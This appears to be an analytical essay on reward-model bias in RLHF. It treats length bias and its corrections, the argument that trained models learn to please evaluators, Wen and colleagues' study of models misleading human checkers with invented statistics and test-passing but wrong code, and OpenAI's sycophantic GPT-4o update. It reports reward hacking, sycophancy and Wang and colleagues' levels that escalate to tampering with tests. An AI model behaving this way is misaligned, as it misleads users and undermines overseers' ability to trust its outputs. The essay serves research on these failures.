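With the penalty, a policy in training gets the most reward for the blunt guess, where before it got the most for the padded answer. A test set that contains only careful answers, with and without padding, misses this because it doesn't include the blunt guess. On that test set the penalty looks like a complete success, since the reward model has switched from preferring the padded version to preferring the concise one.

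One could add blunt guesses to the test set, but *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that the problem goes deeper. Suppose φ measures the length of an answer and *g* is the weight that best describes how a reward model's scores depend on length in the test data, allowing for other features. A common kind of correction is

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y)$$

On the same test data, the corrected scores have a length weight of exactly zero, and the weights on confidence, agreement and other features do not change. The correction is therefore certain to pass a length test on that data. But *g* depends on the set of answers as well as the reward model. The trained policy writes different answers, in which length may correlate with different features, so the length weight on those answers need not be zero.

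The paper then proves that no score computed only from a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test data the same, and changes only the model from which training starts. With four different starting models, the same correction leads to four outcomes:

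- a real improvement
- an improvement accompanied by a shift towards another bias
- a shift towards another bias with no improvement
- a loss of quality without such a shift.

This is possible because the best policy depends on both the rewards and how likely the starting model was to write each answer. The test data contain no information about those probabilities.

Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty. A correction that stretches or compresses the scores can therefore change how hard the policy optimizes without affecting the test result.

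The theorem shows that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. The way to check for them is to sample answers from policies trained with and without the correction, then measure the answers' quality and several possible biases. Best-of-*N* sampling can replace the training and takes less compute. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and starting from at least two different models. This check can't detect a shift towards a feature that nobody measured.

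### Two published length corrections

Post-hoc calibration, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025, corrects the scores of finished reward models. It fits a smooth curve to the typical score at each length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. When Fein and colleagues tried it on AlpacaEval answers, it almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward, which is the measure of length bias it was designed to reduce. The average size of that correlation across the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

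That correlation pools answers to different prompts, however. Suppose answers to a prompt for a definition run about 50 tokens and score 1, while answers to a prompt for an essay run about 500 tokens and score 3. Even if length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same prompt, longer answers will score higher in the pooled data. Subtracting that trend penalizes longer answers to the same prompt, and these are the answers that best-of-*N* sampling and reinforcement learning compare.

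Something similar happened on AlpacaEval. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On school maths problems, all five models favoured longer answers after the correction, and four of the correlations were stronger than before. The table gives averages for the five reward models when choosing the best of 64 answers.

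| | No correction | Post-hoc calibration | Linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of correlation within prompts, AlpacaEval | 0.10 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Size of correlation within prompts, maths | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy, maths | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

The differences in accuracy are small on average, though calibration lowered one reward model's accuracy by 3.6 points. Fein and colleagues were also comparing a rival method with their own. But the criticism also applies to their linear correction, since *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that it improved results for only four of the five reward models.

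ODIN, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes length bias while the reward model is being trained. It gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to follow length and the other to be independent of it, and discards the first before RLHF. This design resembles Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert. Beigi and colleagues included ODIN in their comparisons, which show how a method designed for length affects sycophancy. The figures are for Llama-2-7B.

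| Training | Average length | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 346 tokens | 71.8% | 77.4 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 271 tokens | 57.6% | 67.8 |
| ODIN | 198 tokens | 52.3% | 64.1 |

ODIN reduced sycophancy by almost 20 points, but the KL penalty, which targets no particular bias, achieved most of that reduction with a smaller loss of helpfulness. ODIN's advantage over the KL penalty was much larger for length than for sycophancy. The other two models showed the same pattern. Removing the length bias probably had little specific effect on sycophancy, and most of the reduction came from limiting everything the model learned from PPO, including how to be helpful.

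*Reward Bias Substitution* surveyed 30 published works on correcting bias in preference learning and found none that reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias. Five showed a loss of quality in at least one setting, counting the new tests of post-hoc calibration and the linear correction. Another twelve showed that the trained policy improved but did not report what happened to a stated list of other biases. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

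## What did length bias add to the argument that models learn to please evaluators?

The argument that models trained on approval learn to please their evaluators has several steps, and evidence for one does not automatically support the rest:

1. Evaluators make systematic errors, which favour some kinds of answer over others and so don't cancel out.
2. Reward models learn those errors along with the evaluators' good judgments.
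3. Optimization finds answers that benefit from the errors and makes them more common.
4. The trained model looks better than before, because developers test it with evaluators who make the same errors.
5. The problem gets worse as answers become harder to check.

In the conference talk *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) similarly treated RLHF as a series of approximations, each of which can take the result further from the goal.

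### Which steps length supports

The length findings most strongly support the claim that policies exploit biases in their reward models. The raters behind the WebGPT data preferred longer answers only slightly, but training a policy with PPO against a reward model of their preferences more than doubled the length of its answers.

The findings do less to show that evaluators err, because the longer answers that raters chose often said more.

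It is also doubtful how much of the error reward models learned from people. RLCD used no human raters, and the reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests favoured longer answers when people usually did not. A policy that exploits such a reward model writes answers that people would rate lower, which is a failure of RLHF but not really an example of pleasing people.

Developers can tell whether raters like padding or only the reward model scores it highly by running RLHF again with new human comparisons of the trained policy's answers. Interconnects' *Specifying objectives in RLHF*, an account of Schulman's talk, gives repetitive text as a sign of over-optimization that a second round will probably remove, because raters dislike it. Padding should disappear in the same way if only the reward model scores it highly, but survive or grow if raters like it.

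In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of RLHF's flaws, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write that features the reward model overvalues become steadily more common in the answers raters compare, while features it undervalues disappear. Once a policy has stopped writing short answers, raters may never see one they could prefer.

Length bias also gives some support to the claim that exploiting evaluators looks like improvement. A developer who relied on AI judges would have counted Singhal and colleagues' length-only policy as a success. But some of the longer answers probably were better, so the judges were not entirely wrong.

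Evidence of length bias does not support the claim that the problem grows with difficulty. A reader can see that an answer is long whether the question is easy or hard, and the length studies did not vary how hard the answers were to check. Yet Cotra's worry about much more capable systems depends on that claim. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, explains that the problem would grow because AI keeps improving, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can evaluate reliably does not keep pace.

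### Who made the connection in 2023

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had already linked verbosity to raters' preferences and over-optimization, but only in a line about the model's faults. The best-known warnings about evaluators in 2023 used other examples.

Casper and colleagues sort RLHF's problems into tractable ones, which better methods could solve, and fundamental ones, which RLHF cannot fully overcome. One problem they call fundamental is that people can be misled, which lets a model gain approval it doesn't deserve. Their examples are sycophancy and sounding confident when wrong, which can win a model better ratings. They add that it remains unclear how much of the sycophancy RLHF causes. Interconnects welcomed the survey but said that, from a technical point of view, many of the labels should be swapped.

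Other examples in the survey fit the argument about hard tasks better than length bias does, because they concern errors that evaluators could not see. Researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object, but the raters saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. Casper and colleagues also cite a study by Saunders and colleagues in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

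In another 2023 talk, reported by The Decoder, Schulman raised a concern about truthfulness. He said that RLHF relied on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that raters sometimes lacked the information to verify a claim. Long answers made this worse because they usually mixed true and false statements, and 100 lines of code might contain a single mistake. He also said that raters were finding it hard to keep up with the models. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Sharma and colleagues cited their sycophancy results as evidence that developers will need scalable oversight, or ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily judge.

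Length featured more in a different debate, about whether RLHF had achieved much at all. *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, a lecture that accompanies a textbook on RLHF, says that from about 2023 the method had a reputation as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed the tone, formatting and length of answers but added no new ability. Singhal and colleagues' results were easy to read as support for this view. People who fear that RLHF will teach models to fool people can cite the same experiment, but their worry is very different.

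Researchers mostly linked length bias to pleasing evaluators later. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) lists verbosity, assertiveness and sycophancy among the traits that lead people to approve flawed answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives verbose, confident-sounding answers as an example of over-optimization, then discusses sycophancy as a form of misalignment.

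In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman suggested that biases in labelling might contribute to verbosity, because training tends to consider one message at a time. A short reply that asks what the user meant, or invites a follow-up, looks incomplete beside one that covers every possibility, even if it would lead to a better conversation. If so, length bias resembles the case of the robotic hand, since raters judge the part of the result they can see. Schulman was not sure that this was the whole explanation. He said that people often like big "info dumps" and may mind boilerplate less when the text appears instantly.

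### What researchers could learn by counting words

Length gave the argument a quantity that researchers could measure exactly. They can easily count the tokens in every answer from a training run, which let Singhal and colleagues calculate what share of the reward gain came with longer answers. Agreement sycophancy is harder to measure because someone has to decide what the user believes, whether the answer endorses it and whether the belief deserves endorsement.

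Length also let researchers study over-optimization without judging what was true. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used an artificial "gold" reward model in place of people because measuring true quality throughout training was too expensive. Interconnects expressed frustration that public research relied on such simulations. Researchers could track length in ordinary training runs on real preference data. However, a word count cannot separate padding from useful detail.

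Answers also grew longer in training runs that people considered successful. Older examples of reward hacking tend to be obvious failures. Wen and colleagues mention a boat in a computer game that circled to hit the same target repeatedly, and a summarization model that scored high on an automatic measure with barely readable text. But as OpenAI's Reddit summaries grew longer, raters continued to prefer them, even when length was controlled for. The length findings suggest that a model can get better while exploiting its reward model, which makes the exploitation easier to excuse.

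### Is length too harmless to count?

Readers can see that an answer is long, and reading it usually takes only a little more of their time. In a comparison of earlier work, Wen and colleagues similarly class Singhal and colleagues' result as unintended by the developers but not misleading to people. They argue that, in general, reward hacking does less damage when people can recognise and reject bad outputs.

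The evidence does not fully support that classification. Wen and colleagues describe the result as long, lower-quality answers to Stack Exchange questions, but AI judges preferred those answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. The comparison also did not test whether the extra length misled people, because the judges were models.

Evaluators can see how long an answer is but may not be able to tell how valuable it is. OpenAI's researchers noticed longer summaries two years before the company released ChatGPT with a similar fault. Seeing that answers had grown longer was not enough to work out how much of the growth to remove. The objection is still right about the stakes, because padding mostly wastes words and would be a poor guide to how much harm other exploits might do.

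Researchers began correcting for length almost immediately. Shen and colleagues published their method in the same month that Singhal and colleagues published their findings, AlpacaEval added length control the next year, and some newer reward models penalise verbose answers. An optimist could reasonably conclude that developers find and remove such biases.

Length was an unusually easy bias to address, however, because researchers could measure it. A developer can subtract a penalty for every hundred tokens, but has no comparable way to count convincing but wrong arguments. Even for length, some corrections had side effects, including a loss of factual accuracy in one training run. These results are encouraging for biases that developers can measure, but offer much less evidence about the rest.

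Length bias provides no evidence for the Sycophant in Cotra's essay, because a preference for length is only a statistical shortcut. The policy does not need to know who the rater is or what the rater believes, and a redundant paragraph does not suggest an intention to deceive. But this objection does not rule out the more modest hypothesis that models learn to please evaluators, which does not require the model to have goals.

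Wang and colleagues think that shortcuts may develop into more serious reward hacking, which they arrange in four levels. Verbosity and sycophancy are at the lowest level, where a policy exaggerates surface features. At the second level, the policy fabricates reasoning or finds other ways to reach a rewarded answer without doing the work. At the third it exploits the evaluator's blind spots, and at the fourth it tampers with the tests or tools that evaluators depend on. Wang and colleagues propose that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a general strategy of treating the evaluator as something separate from the task.

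The idea that learning to exploit length bias leads models to exploit evaluators in other ways is still a conjecture. Beigi and colleagues' experiment offers little support for it, because a detector trained on examples of length exploitation identified cheating on programming tests only slightly better than chance. But the experiment tested a detector, and a policy might generalise differently.

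### Evaluators who could not check

Wen and colleagues came closer to testing what happens when answers are hard to check. They asked whether ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to produce deception, would make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers were right. They call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with PPO in separate runs against two reward models, a task-specific one built from people's evaluations of similar arguments and a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs for difficult coding problems. It received a reward of 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because a pilot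 study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering, and 10 students who knew Python. These evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more when they were right. Each model answered 250 sampled questions per task, for which the researchers knew the correct results.

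RLHF raised approval but hardly changed how often the models were correct. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | QuALITY, task-specific reward | QuALITY, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
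| Wrong answers approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF with the task-specific reward, the evaluators chose the wrong one of two options more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

A little algebra shows what kind of mistake became more common. Let *F* be the share of all answers that evaluators wrongly approve and *M* the share that they wrongly reject. If *C* is the share of answers that are correct, the error rate *E* and the approval rate *A* are

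$$E = F + M, \qquad A = C + F - M$$

If *C* stays the same, the changes are

$$\Delta F = \frac{\Delta E + \Delta A}{2}, \qquad \Delta M = \frac{\Delta E - \Delta A}{2}$$

For programming, wrongful approvals rose by about 14 points and wrongful rejections did not change. With the general reward on QuALITY, wrongful approvals rose by about 8 points and wrongful rejections fell by 1 point. Both results fit the claim that RLHF made errors more convincing. With the task-specific reward, wrongful approvals rose by about 11 points, but wrongful rejections also rose by about 5. The rise in wrongful rejections could be chance in a sample of 250. If it is real, the arguments had become harder to judge in general, and persuasiveness was only part of the problem.

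Carelessness by the evaluators is an unlikely explanation. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of them, depending on the set-up. They used the full three minutes on QuALITY both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, it became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, therefore seems to have caused the problem.

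The models misled people in ways that had little to do with word count. On QuALITY, the trained model invented statistics, picked misleading quotations and defended wrong answers more consistently than the untrained model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Evaluators noticed these switches. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

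This study is much better evidence than length bias that RLHF can exploit errors people fail to see. It does not fully test whether the problem grows with difficulty, because it did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' ability. Giving some evaluators three minutes and others an hour would test that more directly. Evaluators also had very little time to read. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so most of them could have read only part of it. In the programming experiment, the researchers wrote the reward themselves to imitate how people check code, so it did not test whether a reward model would learn the weaknesses in human checking from preference data.

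The results also show that a model can mislead people without any evidence that it intended to. An earlier method examined internal activations and could detect almost perfectly when a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs was writing them. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, it performed little better than chance. The model may have had no internal signal of deception, in which case it misled people through learned habits, much as another model might pad its answers. Or the method may have been unsuited to the task.

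### When users' approval became a reward

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

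The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers to the reward signals used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user rating a single reply can judge whether it was pleasant to read, but may not yet know whether its advice was good.

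The clearest parallel with the stepwise argument is how the model passed its tests. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and found that they seemed to like it. Casper and colleagues had warned that when human approval both trains and evaluates a model, the failures of training and evaluation will be correlated. OpenAI's test could easily repeat the error in training because it relied partly on the same kind of rating as the reward.

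OpenAI's other standard evaluations also looked good, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway because users had responded positively, a decision it later called wrong. A simple token count would have shown a large increase in answer length, but detecting the sycophancy required either a test built for it or trust in the testers' impressions.

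The cause is less clear, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not separately measure the effect of each change. If the company is right about its main reward signal, the episode also shows that a reward can restrain sycophancy as well as encourage it. The fault was not especially hard to see, since OpenAI decided after only a weekend of monitoring that something was wrong, even though many individual ratings may have favoured the update.
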